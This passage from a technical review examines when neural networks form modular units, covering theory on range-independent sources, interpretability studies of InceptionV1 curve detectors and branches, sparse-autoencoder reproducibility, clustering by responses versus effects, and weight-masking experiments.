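If some input has both sources at their lowest values, the mixed unit needs $b = b_1 + b_2$. Mixing then uses more energy than separation, because $(b_1 + b_2)^2$ exceeds $b_1^2 + b_2^2$. If the two sources never reach their lowest values together, a smaller $b$ is enough and mixing can save energy. When separation uses less energy, adding the weight penalty does not change which option is better, because separating the sources never increases that penalty if the size of each source's encoding stays the same.

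### The condition

The general condition covers any number of sources, including correlated ones. Let $\bar s_j$ be source $j$ minus its average, with its sign flipped if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The optimal network is modular if and only if, for every set of weights $w$ that mixes at least two sources,

$$\Big(\min_i \sum_j w_j \bar s_j^{[i]}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar s_j \bar s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i \bar s_j^{[i]}\Big)^2,$$

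where $i$ runs over the examples in the dataset. The left side is the squared bias of a mixed unit, adjusted for correlations between the sources. The right side is the total squared bias of the separate units that could replace it. If even one set of weights breaks the inequality, the optimal network contains mixed units.

The coefficient $\lambda$ does not appear in the condition. How often each combination of input values occurs matters only through the averages and pairwise correlations. Apart from these, the condition depends only on the extremes of the inputs.

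Two sources are range independent if the range of values one can take does not depend on the value of the other. The data then contain all four combinations of the two sources' extreme values. If the data contain these combinations for every pair of sources, the optimal network is modular, however strongly the sources are correlated. An earlier proof by Whittington and colleagues required the sources to be statistically independent.

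### An example with nine combinations

Suppose two sources each take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. One network has a unit for each source, with activities $s_1 + 1$ and $s_2 + 1$. Another mixes the sources in both units, with activities $(s_1 + s_2 + b)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1 - s_2 + b)/\sqrt2$. Both networks allow perfect reconstruction of the sources and have the same weight cost, so we can fairly compare their average squared activity.

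When all nine combinations occur, $s_1 + s_2$ can be as low as $-2$, so the mixed network needs $b = 2$. When the four corners are missing, at least one source is always zero, so $b = 1$ is enough. The third dataset in this table includes all nine combinations, but its sources are strongly dependent. 75% of the examples are spread evenly over the three combinations in which $s_1 = s_2$, and the rest are spread evenly over the other six.

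| Data | Mutual information between sources | Energy, separate units | Energy, mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally common | 0 bits | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Five left after removing the corners, equally common | 0.42 bits | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| All nine, 75% with $s_1 = s_2$ | 0.52 bits | 3.33 | 5.33 |

Removing the corners makes the optimal network mix the sources, although they remain uncorrelated. With $w = (1,1)$, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 2, so the inequality fails. In the third dataset the sources share more information than in the second, yet the optimal network keeps them apart. Ranking these two datasets by statistical dependence would therefore give the wrong order for predicting where the network separates the sources.

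The condition can also be described geometrically, using the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around the data points. In the first dataset, the band forms a square, which meets the condition because it contains a circle of radius 1. The second dataset lacks the corners, so the band forms a diamond that cuts through the circle, and the condition fails. In the third, the correlation turns the circle into a tilted ellipse, which still fits inside the square, so the condition holds.

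Removing only the corner $(-1,-1)$ is enough to cause mixing on such a coarse grid, since the left side of the condition falls to 1.28 for equal weights, below the 1.53 on the right side. Removing the central combination $(0,0)$ changes nothing, because it leaves all four corners in place.

### Tests in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues checked the condition by numerically optimising linear autoencoders on many datasets. The condition correctly predicted which datasets produced mixed units, whereas a measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not. The proof does not cover nonlinear networks, so there they tested only the broader prediction that missing corners should cause more mixing than other changes to the data.

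One test used images of 9 by 9 pixels, divided into nine regions of nine pixels, with a single pixel switched on. The network had to report which region contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). It had one hidden layer of 25 ReLU units, and its training penalised large weights and high activity. When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden units split into one population for "what" and another for "where". Networks trained without these penalties also learned the task, but their hidden units mixed the two. The split also appeared when letter-like shapes replaced the single pixel.

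The experimenters then changed which combinations appeared in training. Removing several combinations from one corner of the nine-by-nine grid of "what" and "where" values produced mixed units, but removing just one did not, probably because its neighbours are almost as extreme and a mixed unit would still need nearly the same bias. Removing combinations along the diagonals, or duplicating some to correlate the two values, caused less mixing than removing a corner at a comparable level of statistical dependence. A nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and an image autoencoder with six known factors showed the same pattern.

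For recurrent networks, the sources were waves of different frequencies. When a linear network had to produce two of these waves, the optimal units mixed them if one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other, because such waves never reach certain combinations of extremes. If the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the units separated the waves, because they eventually came arbitrarily close to every combination. Other ratios, such as 3 to 2, also led to separation in simulations, though Dorrell and colleagues could prove this only in limited cases.

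They also applied the theory to two recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area whose grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations. Butler and colleagues found that grid cells kept a purely spatial code when rewards were present, while Boccara and colleagues found cells that mixed position with reward. Position and reward were statistically dependent in both experiments, but some combinations of the two were impossible only in Boccara's, where reward locations were fixed. Simulated networks reproduced this difference. As the share of simulated rooms with fixed rewards increased, the networks kept position and reward in separate units until every room had fixed rewards. Explaining known results supports the theory less than a successful prediction would.

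### Which factors count as sources

In an autoencoder, the sources are properties of the data rather than classes. The theory therefore offers a reason, missing from the pattern-based definition, for a network to form units around recurring properties without labels. It also suggests why patterns might separate better than classes. Wheels and fur can occur together, separately or not at all, so all four corners are possible. Mutually exclusive classes never occur together, so the range guarantee does not apply to them, although they could still separate under the general condition.

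In a supervised network, however, the task determines which sources matter. The "what" and "where" values were both properties of the image and the two outputs the network had to produce, so their separation fits both definitions. A recurrent experiment is more informative because the factors the network had to produce differed from those it received. Dorrell and colleagues gave a network pulses at two frequencies and trained it to output waves at the sum and the difference of those frequencies. Whether the units separated depended on the ratio between the two output frequencies, so the relevant factors were the outputs.

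*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different training penalty. In one task, the network had to apply four independent functions to its inputs and mix the results only at the end. Its first three layers formed four modules, one for each function, and the final layer did the mixing. When the task instead required mixing the inputs before applying the functions, the network had to find the right combinations of inputs as well as the modules.

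Penalising activity and weights during training also affects factors that the task does not use. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) note in *Convex Efficient Coding* that units irrelevant to the network's function will then have low activity. If a network only reports outlines, a group of units that encodes shape should therefore become nearly inactive, which makes responses without a use less of a problem.

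### Neurons that specialise to local features

A factor can also matter for only some inputs. A network that estimates resale prices might need to use the frame material of bicycles but the load capacity of wagons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer connects fully to the next. The inputs fall into $K$ clusters, and within each cluster the correct output depends on a different direction in the input. The network is given only inputs and correct outputs, without cluster labels.

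In this theory, a neuron is specialised if its weight vector lies almost entirely in the space spanned by one cluster's average input and that cluster's predictive direction. Such a neuron combines information about which cluster an input belongs to with the feature that is predictive within that cluster.

The paper proves that such neurons form early in training, under these assumptions:

- The inputs come from $K$ equally likely, round Gaussian clusters in $2K$ dimensions, and all the cluster averages and predictive directions are at right angles to one another.
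- The correct output is the same cubic function of the predictive direction in every cluster.
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with extremely small initial hidden weights and output weights of zero.
- Training follows the exact average gradient in continuous time, as if the network had unlimited data and took infinitely small steps.

For almost every random starting point, each neuron then aligns arbitrarily closely with a single cluster if the initial weights are small enough. The cluster depends on the neuron's random initial direction. With at least $K\ln(K/\eta)$ neurons, every cluster has at least one neuron aligned with it with probability at least $1-\eta$. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, that is 196 neurons. The theorem does not show that the alignment lasts until the end of training.

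The experiments tested fully trained networks with 4,096 hidden units and 25 well-separated clusters. About 16% of the active ReLU neurons were specialised, compared with none when the experimenters randomised the directions of the weights. But alignment did not guarantee an exclusive response, as only 66% of the specialised ReLU neurons drew more than half of their activation energy (mean squared activity) from their own cluster. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, 78% of active neurons were specialised, but only 46% of those met that standard. A neuron's classification could therefore depend on whether an experimenter looked at its weights or its responses.

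Another theorem describes a benefit of specialisation. A multilayer perceptron can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of clusters, $K$, whereas certain methods that use a single set of features for all inputs cannot. The theorem assumes that the cluster is perfectly visible in the input and that the network finds the best fit within a limit on its weights, but it does not show that ordinary training finds that fit. Abedsoltan and colleagues also mention work by Kawata and colleagues in which, under different assumptions, a plain network failed to detect clusters as efficiently as a mixture of experts did.

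These neurons partly fit both definitions. A cluster resembles a class or a domain, and the predictive direction resembles a pattern that is useful only within that cluster. In the theorem about training, every cluster has its own feature, so the theorem cannot show whether a network would share one neuron between clusters that need the same feature, as bicycles and wagons might.

Earlier studies cited by Abedsoltan and colleagues found that neurons trained on exclusive-or tasks specialised to four clusters. In the drawings, these clusters would correspond to the four combinations of shape and outline, so a network trained on the exclusive-or label might build detectors for combinations instead of the separate shape and outline groups assumed in the example. Dorrell and colleagues' theory describes networks that reconstruct their sources, so it does not establish which of the two this network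 would build.

### Idealised networks and known sources

In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, "mixed" describes single units. In the nine-combination example, the mixed network's two units encode the sum and the difference of the sources, as the earlier pair of mixed units did with wheels and fur. An experimenter who ablated subspaces of this network would find two modules, although by the theory's definition it has none.

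Non-negative activity ties the sources to single units. Without that constraint, the representation could be rotated without penalty, and nothing would favour units over other directions. This fits the difference Saha and colleagues found between softplus units, whose activity is always positive, and tanh units, whose activity can be negative. In the tanh networks, even a search for the best regrouping of whole units reached a double-dissociation score of only 0.08, far below what a rotation achieved. But that study was not designed to test this theory, and the two activation functions differ in other ways.

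The theory also assumes perfect reconstruction, but a real network may save energy by reconstructing a very rare corner of the data badly. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 1%. The optimal network was modular when the penalty for reconstruction errors was high, but it mixed the sources when the penalty was lower.

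The original theory also assumes that the network receives the sources directly, whereas an image classifier receives pixels in which the factors are mixed. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends the condition to inputs that are linear mixtures of the sources. If two sources affect the input in similar ways, the weight cost favors encoding them in similar ways too. This can change whether an optimal network mixes or separates the sources, in either direction, and the result now also depends on $\lambda$. The extension does not cover real images, which combine factors nonlinearly.

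Testing any of these predictions requires knowing the sources. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated but range independent. Each unit in the network encoded one object, but when the analysis left out one of the three, the units that encoded it appeared to mix the other two. Recordings of real neurons present a related problem. *INTENSE* (2026), which presents a method for analysing calcium imaging, found that many neurons seemed to respond to several aspects of behaviour, but that most carried information about only one once the analysis controlled for correlations between those aspects. This correction works only for measured variables, and nobody has a complete list of the variables for a network trained on photographs.

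## What units respond to and what they affect

Researchers who lack such a list can inspect a trained network and write down what they find. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Zoom In* (2020) for InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained to label photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They found units that responded to edges and curves in its early layers, and units that responded to wheels and floppy ears in later layers.

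### Detectors for curves and dog heads

One of InceptionV1's early layers contains units that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit prefers curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these units detect curves. Several concern what the units respond to. For example, adjusting an image by computer to make one of the units as active as possible produces an image of curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit gradually stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation became active. Another argument concerns what the units affect. The later units that depend on them respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.

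*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) closely examined one of these units and found that it tracks curves only to a degree. The unit was active in 11% of cases across the dataset. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, but tracing the activity back to the previous layer showed that the curves in them were responsible. Plain drawings of curves raised its activity by up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how active the unit was for each. Strong activity reliably meant a curve but was rare, and extrapolating from his labels suggested that most images with curves left the unit inactive or barely active. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. When they weighted cases by the unit's activity, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

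Further into the network, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. Two mirrored pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and the unit combines them. ImageNet has about a hundred classes of dog, so the unit is useful for many classes and is not a module for any one of them. If someone merged the breeds into a single "dog" class, the same unit would look much more like a class module.

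Other units had mixed selectivity. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible property in common. Another layer had a unit that detected cars by their windows above wheels, but the next layer spread the car signal over several units that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it saves units and that later layers can still recover both signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They therefore define a feature, their basic element of a network, as a direction in the representation.

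The same researchers sorted the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1 into families in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020). Line detectors, for instance, made up about a quarter of the third layer. But they describe the families as ad hoc and suspect that only some are "real", while others are just convenient. The survey makes a good case that many early units respond to recognisable patterns, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy each class would lose without those units.

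### Detectors that share a branch

Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches, which process the input in parallel and cannot exchange information until they rejoin. The branches are structural modules by design, but nobody assigned them functions. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that similar detectors often ended up in the same branch.

In one layer, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour were in a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If units were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be about $(32/256)^9$, less than one in $10^8$. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related units were in a branch with 96 of 480 units, for which the same calculation gives less than one in $10^{20}$. Voss and colleagues picked these families after browsing the units, which makes a coincidence like this more likely, but chance is still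 an unlikely explanation when the probabilities are this small.

A more serious alternative explanation is that both branches use larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit certain patterns. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features at the same scale, so filter size alone would not explain why the colour detectors gathered in the branch with larger filters in one layer and the curve detectors did so in the other.

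AlexNet, an earlier classifier, had its first layers split into two branches so that it could be trained on two processors. In the first layer, one branch formed black-and-white edge detectors and the other formed colour detectors. Voss and colleagues found the same division when they retrained the network, when they split the early layers of other architectures, and when they trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. The Places result resembles the test of changing the labels while looking for the same parts, but it is a weaker test because the photographs changed too. It also concerns early layers, where shared edge and colour detectors are least surprising.

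The division may not depend on branches. In two versions of InceptionV1 without branches in the first two layers, Voss and colleagues decomposed the sizes of the weights between those layers into their main directions of variation. The strongest direction separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to follow frequency (how fine the detail is). They then built a small network with four early branches, which specialised by both colour and frequency.

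Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, found a similar division in branched networks that generate images. For images of animals, the branches separated fur, whiskers and spots, patterns that many animals share.

The evidence is less clear in later layers. AlexNet's later branches seemed to contain dozens of small clusters of units, which Voss and colleagues found hard to tell apart from noise. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) re-examines the later layers of InceptionV1 with a method designed to handle mixed selectivity.

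### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that an experimenter trains on the activity of the first. It rewrites a layer's representation $x$ as a sum of directions, of which only a few are active for any one input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. There are usually more features than units in the layer. Training minimises the average of

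$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

where every direction has length 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps the $k$ most active features for each input and sets the others to zero.

The earlier example of two units with activities $w+f$ and $w-f$ shows why this can separate patterns. Here the strengths of wheels and fur are called $a$ and $b$, to avoid confusion with the features, so the activities are $a+b$ and $a-b$. A photograph with wheels but no fur, $a=1$ and $b=0$, gives the representation $(1,1)$. The autoencoder can reconstruct it from one feature in the direction $(1,1)$ with an activity of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, or from two features that each copy one unit, with a total activity of 2. The single wheel feature therefore gives a lower penalty. The same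 is true of a fur feature in the direction $(1,-1)$ for a photograph with fur but no wheels. So if most photographs show only one of the two patterns, the penalty pushes the autoencoder to learn separate features for wheels and fur, even though both units mix them.

These features resemble pattern-based modules because they are learned without class labels and can be active for any class. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports features, including curve detectors, that earlier surveys of single units had missed. It also shows that some units that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

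Sparsity can also favour combinations over simple patterns. A photograph of a dog in a wagon shows both wheels and fur, so $a=b=1$ and the representation is $(2,0)$. Reconstructing it takes a total activity of about 2.83 with separate wheel and fur features, but only 2 with a single feature for the combination. An autoencoder with more features can therefore reduce total activity by giving a common combination its own feature. As the number of features grows, they can shift from simple patterns to combinations, some of which are close to classes.

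The list can also change when only the random seed for training changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with the same data. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared between runs with different seeds. They found the same problem across three language models, two datasets and several types of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the activity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even when both were equally sparse.

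Earlier evidence seemed more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed, based on two seeds in each of three layers. But runs can reconstruct a representation about equally well from different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

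Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a representation rather than a complete list of the features a model actually uses. This is a practical version of the objection that an input has too many patterns. If every feature counted as a module, two researchers who trained autoencoders with different random seeds would find different modules in the same network.

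*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less damaging. It estimates the probability that a feature similar to each one found would appear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial properties of the text. This pattern held across models, layers and autoencoder sizes.

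In an artificial dataset with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that different runs can find the same subspace but divide it differently. If activity spreads evenly in all directions across a plane, for example, any pair of perpendicular directions describes it equally well, so runs that all find the plane may return different pairs. The pattern-based definition can still apply if the whole plane counts as the module, but it then no longer identifies a pattern for each direction. The result for stable features also partly concerns effects, because it includes their contribution to the model's predictions.

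### Measuring responses and effects in the same network

Lange, Rolnick and Kording compared these two kinds of evidence directly. They defined four ways to measure the similarity of two units in the same layer, two based on responses and two based on effects. Let $h_i(x_k)$ be the activity of unit $i$ for image $k$, let $\bar h_i$ be its average activity, and let $K$ be the number of images. The first upstream measure is the size of the covariance:

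$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\left\lvert\sum_{k}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right\rvert.$$

This is high if the two units' activities rise and fall together, or if one consistently rises as the other falls. The second upstream measure compares how small changes in each pixel $x_p$ affect the two units:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij}=\frac1K\left\lvert\sum_k\sum_p \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right\rvert.$$

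The first downstream measure turns this around. It compares how small changes in the two units affect each class score $y_c$ in the final layer:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac1K\left\lvert\sum_k\sum_c \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}\right\rvert.$$

The last measure uses the network's error, $L$, and captures whether the effect of changing one unit depends on the activity of the other:

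$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij}=\frac1K\left\lvert\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right\rvert.$$

Lange and colleagues used each measure in both raw and normalised form. The normalised form divides each measure by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ so that very active or influential units do not dominate. This gave them eight measures.

A layer with four units is enough to show how the two families can disagree. Let shape $s$ be $+1$ for circles and $-1$ for squares, and outline $o$ be $+1$ for thick and $-1$ for thin, with all four combinations equally common. Units 1 and 2 both have activity $s$, and units 3 and 4 both have activity $o$. The network computes a score for thick circles, $h_1+h_3$, and another for thin circles, $h_2-h_4$. Each score is 2 for its own kind of drawing and at most 0 for the others. For a large set of drawings, with $s$ and $o$ as the inputs, three of the measures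 give these similarities:

| Units | What they have in common | Covariance | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Both encode shape | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Both encode outline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Both affect the thick-circle score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | Both affect the thin-circle score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The upstream measures give a shape group and an outline group, as the pattern-based definition would. Output sensitivity gives one group for thick circles and another for thin circles, as the task-based definition would. The error-based measure gives the same two groups as output sensitivity if the error is half the squared difference between the scores and their targets.

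### From similarities to clusters

Lange and colleagues clustered the units by maximising $Q$, the modularity score that Béna and Goodman applied to wiring, but computed it from similarities instead of connections. In the example, the upstream similarities give $Q=0.5$ for the shape and outline groups. They give $Q=-0.5$ for the class groups, because these groups separate every pair of similar units.

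Finding the best clusters exactly is too slow for layers of realistic size, so the experimenters used an approximate search. It repeatedly splits the units into clusters, then moves randomly chosen units between them to look for a higher score. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance.

They ran the procedure on fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The networks in the main experiment had two hidden layers of 64 units each. Follow-up experiments used two layers of 256 units or five layers of 64, which brought the total to more than 300 trained networks. Training used different strengths of three techniques that discourage overfitting: an L2 penalty on squared weights, an L1 penalty on absolute weights, and dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units during training. They excluded networks with a test accuracy below 80% and analysed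 100 untrained networks of each design for comparison.

Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many units. In the main experiment it raised $Q$ more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy could replace a unit that dropout had silenced. The effect was weaker in the wider networks. A high $Q$ can therefore reflect redundancy, and Lange and colleagues treat it only as a rough proxy for modular design.

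The 64-unit layers rarely had more than six clusters, and untrained networks had about as many as trained ones. If the layers had contained ten modules of similar size, one for each digit, they should have had ten clusters. The layers therefore did not divide neatly by class under either family of measures.

### Why the clusters disagreed

In their central comparison, Lange and colleagues scored how well the clusters from one measure predicted those from another in every layer of every network. As described earlier, clusters agreed within each family of measures but little between families. Because each comparison used the same layer of the same network, differences in training or design could not explain this mismatch.

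One possible explanation is that a layer has several almost equally good clusterings, and different measures happen to produce different ones. To check this, the experimenters recalculated $Q$ with the clusters from one measure and the similarities from another, as in the example where it fell to $-0.5$. If both clusterings had suited both measures, $Q$ would have stayed high. The results broadly confirmed the division between upstream and downstream measures, which also appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

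Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it cannot all reflect functions that the networks learned. Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training, and was weak in networks with little regularisation. Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream measures. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream clusters agreed moderately with those from the unnormalised downstream measures, so the amount of disagreement between the two families depends on the training conditions.

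The gap between responses and effects also matters for the curve detectors and branches in InceptionV1, where the clearest evidence concerns responses.

The experiment does not settle which definition of a module is right, because the two families match the definitions only roughly. An upstream cluster may look pattern-based and still follow the classes. If two units respond to every handwritten 3 and to nothing else, their activities rise and fall together, so they have a high covariance. One can see this by splitting the covariance before taking its absolute value:

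$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,h_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,h_j\mid c)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_i\mid c],\,\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid c]\big).$$

The first term measures how the units vary together within a class $c$, and the second measures how their average activities vary together between classes. The first term is zero for two units that only signal the digit 3. A pattern that appears in some 3s but not others would contribute to it. Lange and colleagues used the total covariance, so their clusters could reflect classes, patterns or both. Clustering the units by the first term alone would come closer to the pattern-based definition.

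The downstream measures have a similar ambiguity. Output sensitivity adds up effects on all ten class scores, so a cluster could contain units that all affect the same five digits. The measures also use derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes. Slightly changing a unit's activity might have little effect even if removing the unit would have a large one.

Lange and colleagues think it plausible that the two families would agree more in larger networks and on more structured tasks. They relate the upstream view to research on disentangled representations, and the downstream view to theories that define a representation by its causal role in behaviour. Their results are a reason to treat these as separate goals, because a training method could make responses more orderly without making the effects of different parts more independent.

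### Clusters in the weights

Daniel Filan and colleagues grouped units by their connections instead of their responses or effects on the output. They treated a trained network as a graph in which larger weights are stronger connections. A standard way to score a division of such a graph into groups is the normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_g\frac{W(g,\text{rest})}{W(g,\text{all})}.$$

Here $W(g,\text{rest})$ is the total strength of the connections from group $g$ to other groups, and $W(g,\text{all})$ is the total strength of all connections of its units, counting each connection inside the group twice. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate. If a tenth of each group's connection strength leads outside the group, two groups have an n-cut of 0.2. If two groups of equal size are connected at random, about half of each group's connection strength leads outside and the n-cut is close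 to 1.

Filan's thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, reports that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The second comparison matters because training changes the sizes of weights, and a few very large weights could create apparent clusters by chance.

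The thesis then uses two tests to check whether the clusters have distinct functions. A cluster is important if the network's performance depends on it (a downstream test), and coherent if its units consistently respond to related features of the input (an upstream test). Some, but not all, of the clusters passed both tests. A cluster can pass both without being a module under either definition, because it can matter to overall performance without mattering to one class in particular, and its units can respond to related features without representing a single recurring pattern.

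The dropout results are another reason for caution. Lange and colleagues note that Filan's group also found that dropout makes weights more clusterable, and suggest that redundancy may be the reason. If so, some clusters in the weights could be sets of nearly identical units. Clusterability also depends on how a network is trained, and the thesis develops methods to increase it deliberately.

### Networks with a known answer

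These methods would be easier to judge on a network whose correct parts were known. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) created such a test by constructing the functions their networks had to learn. They described each function as a graph in which logical operations such as AND and OR turn inputs into outputs. Two parts of the graph are input-separable if they use different inputs. A part is reused if its result is used more than once later in the graph.

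Patil and colleagues trained networks on a function with four inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. After standard training, the networks computed the function perfectly. The researchers then estimated the strength of the wiring between each input and output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding the products. The wiring between unrelated inputs and outputs was significantly weaker than the rest in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three.

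Perfect accuracy means that the unrelated inputs did not affect the answers, so the deeper networks had separated the two functions in their behaviour but not in their wiring. This is possible because positive and negative paths can cancel, while the test measures only their absolute sizes. Clustering the weights could miss this kind of functional division.

Another function tested reuse. Its four inputs fed three intermediate operations, which fed two more, each used by eight of the sixteen outputs. A network could therefore compute the function with three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. Standard training didn't produce such a compact solution. Patil and colleagues counted the units needed to account for 90% of the path strength to the outputs, and found that nearly every unit was involved, however wide the network was.

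They then pruned the networks, removing the weakest connections and retraining until the networks could no longer maintain their original accuracy. In most trials, this left two reused units in the second hidden layer but too many units in the first. When they instead removed whole units before pruning connections, choosing the units whose removal they estimated would change the error least, the pruned networks matched the known graph in both respects.

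Patil and colleagues looked for modules without using that graph. They grouped the units in each layer by the later units they connected to, then merged strongly connected groups across layers. Unlike the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, this method does not require a list of functions in advance. It found a shared part more reliably when more outputs used that part. When two parts shared more of their inputs, the method distinguished them less reliably and often put the hidden units in a single module that served the outputs of both.

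If each output counts as a task, a part that serves several outputs fits the pattern-based definition better than the task-based one. However, pruning removed every unit these networks could do without, which encouraged sharing. The results therefore show that shared parts are an efficient solution to some problems, but not that standard training produces them.

*Neural Sculpting* is also relevant to the proposal to define modules by their operations. Patil and colleagues distinguish reusing a result from reusing an operation. Several outputs can use the same unit's result, but a network with a fixed flow of data has to relearn an operation such as AND to apply it to different inputs. Such a network would usually need two groups of units to make two comparisons, even if the operation is the same.

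The method also worked on a simple image task in which networks had to classify two handwritten digits. In 33 of 36 trials, the pruned network had two completely separate modules. Each module used one image to make one classification, so the result is compatible with both definitions.

In a harder task, the networks received images of two digits from 0 to 7, which can each be written as three bits, and had to compute three logical functions that combined those bits. The method usually found the three output modules, but it reliably found separate modules for the two images only in deeper networks. Units in the middle layers rarely separated and often formed one cluster. Patil and colleagues suggest that even their deepest networks may have had too few layers to reproduce the structure of the task, although all of them reached 98% accuracy. Depth had a similar effect on the results for the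 logical functions. When a function had five levels of operations and the network had fewer layers, the method still found the parts that used different inputs, but merged the intermediate and output parts into a single module.

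## Experiments that remove parts of a network

Removing parts of a network can show what the network loses without them, which finding clusters alone does not. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) removed individual weights instead of units, because two functions can use the same unit through different connections. They chose which weights to remove by training a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed.

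### Learning which weights to keep

The experimenters train a network normally and freeze its weights. They then choose a target function, such as one of two calculations the network can perform, and search for a small set of weights that still performs it.

Each weight $w_i$ gets an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it. At every step of the search, the method draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and computes

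$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right),\qquad b_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The network then uses $b_iw_i$ in place of $w_i$. With this formula, the probability of keeping a weight is exactly $\sigma(l_i)$, which starts at 0.9. Because $b_i$ jumps between 0 and 1, it has no useful gradient, so the method adjusts $l_i$ with the gradient of $s_i$, which changes smoothly.

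The search minimises

$$L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i .$$

The first term is the network's error on the target function. The second pushes every $l_i$ down, so a weight is likely to be kept only if the target function depends on it. After training, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. Csordás and colleagues set $\alpha$ by training a mask on the network's whole task, raising $\alpha$ until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly. They allowed the mask only to keep or remove weights, because rescaling them could change what the network computes.

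The kept weights are sufficient for the target function. To test whether other functions also need them, the experimenters invert the mask, which removes those weights and keeps the rest.

### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights when it repeats a function.

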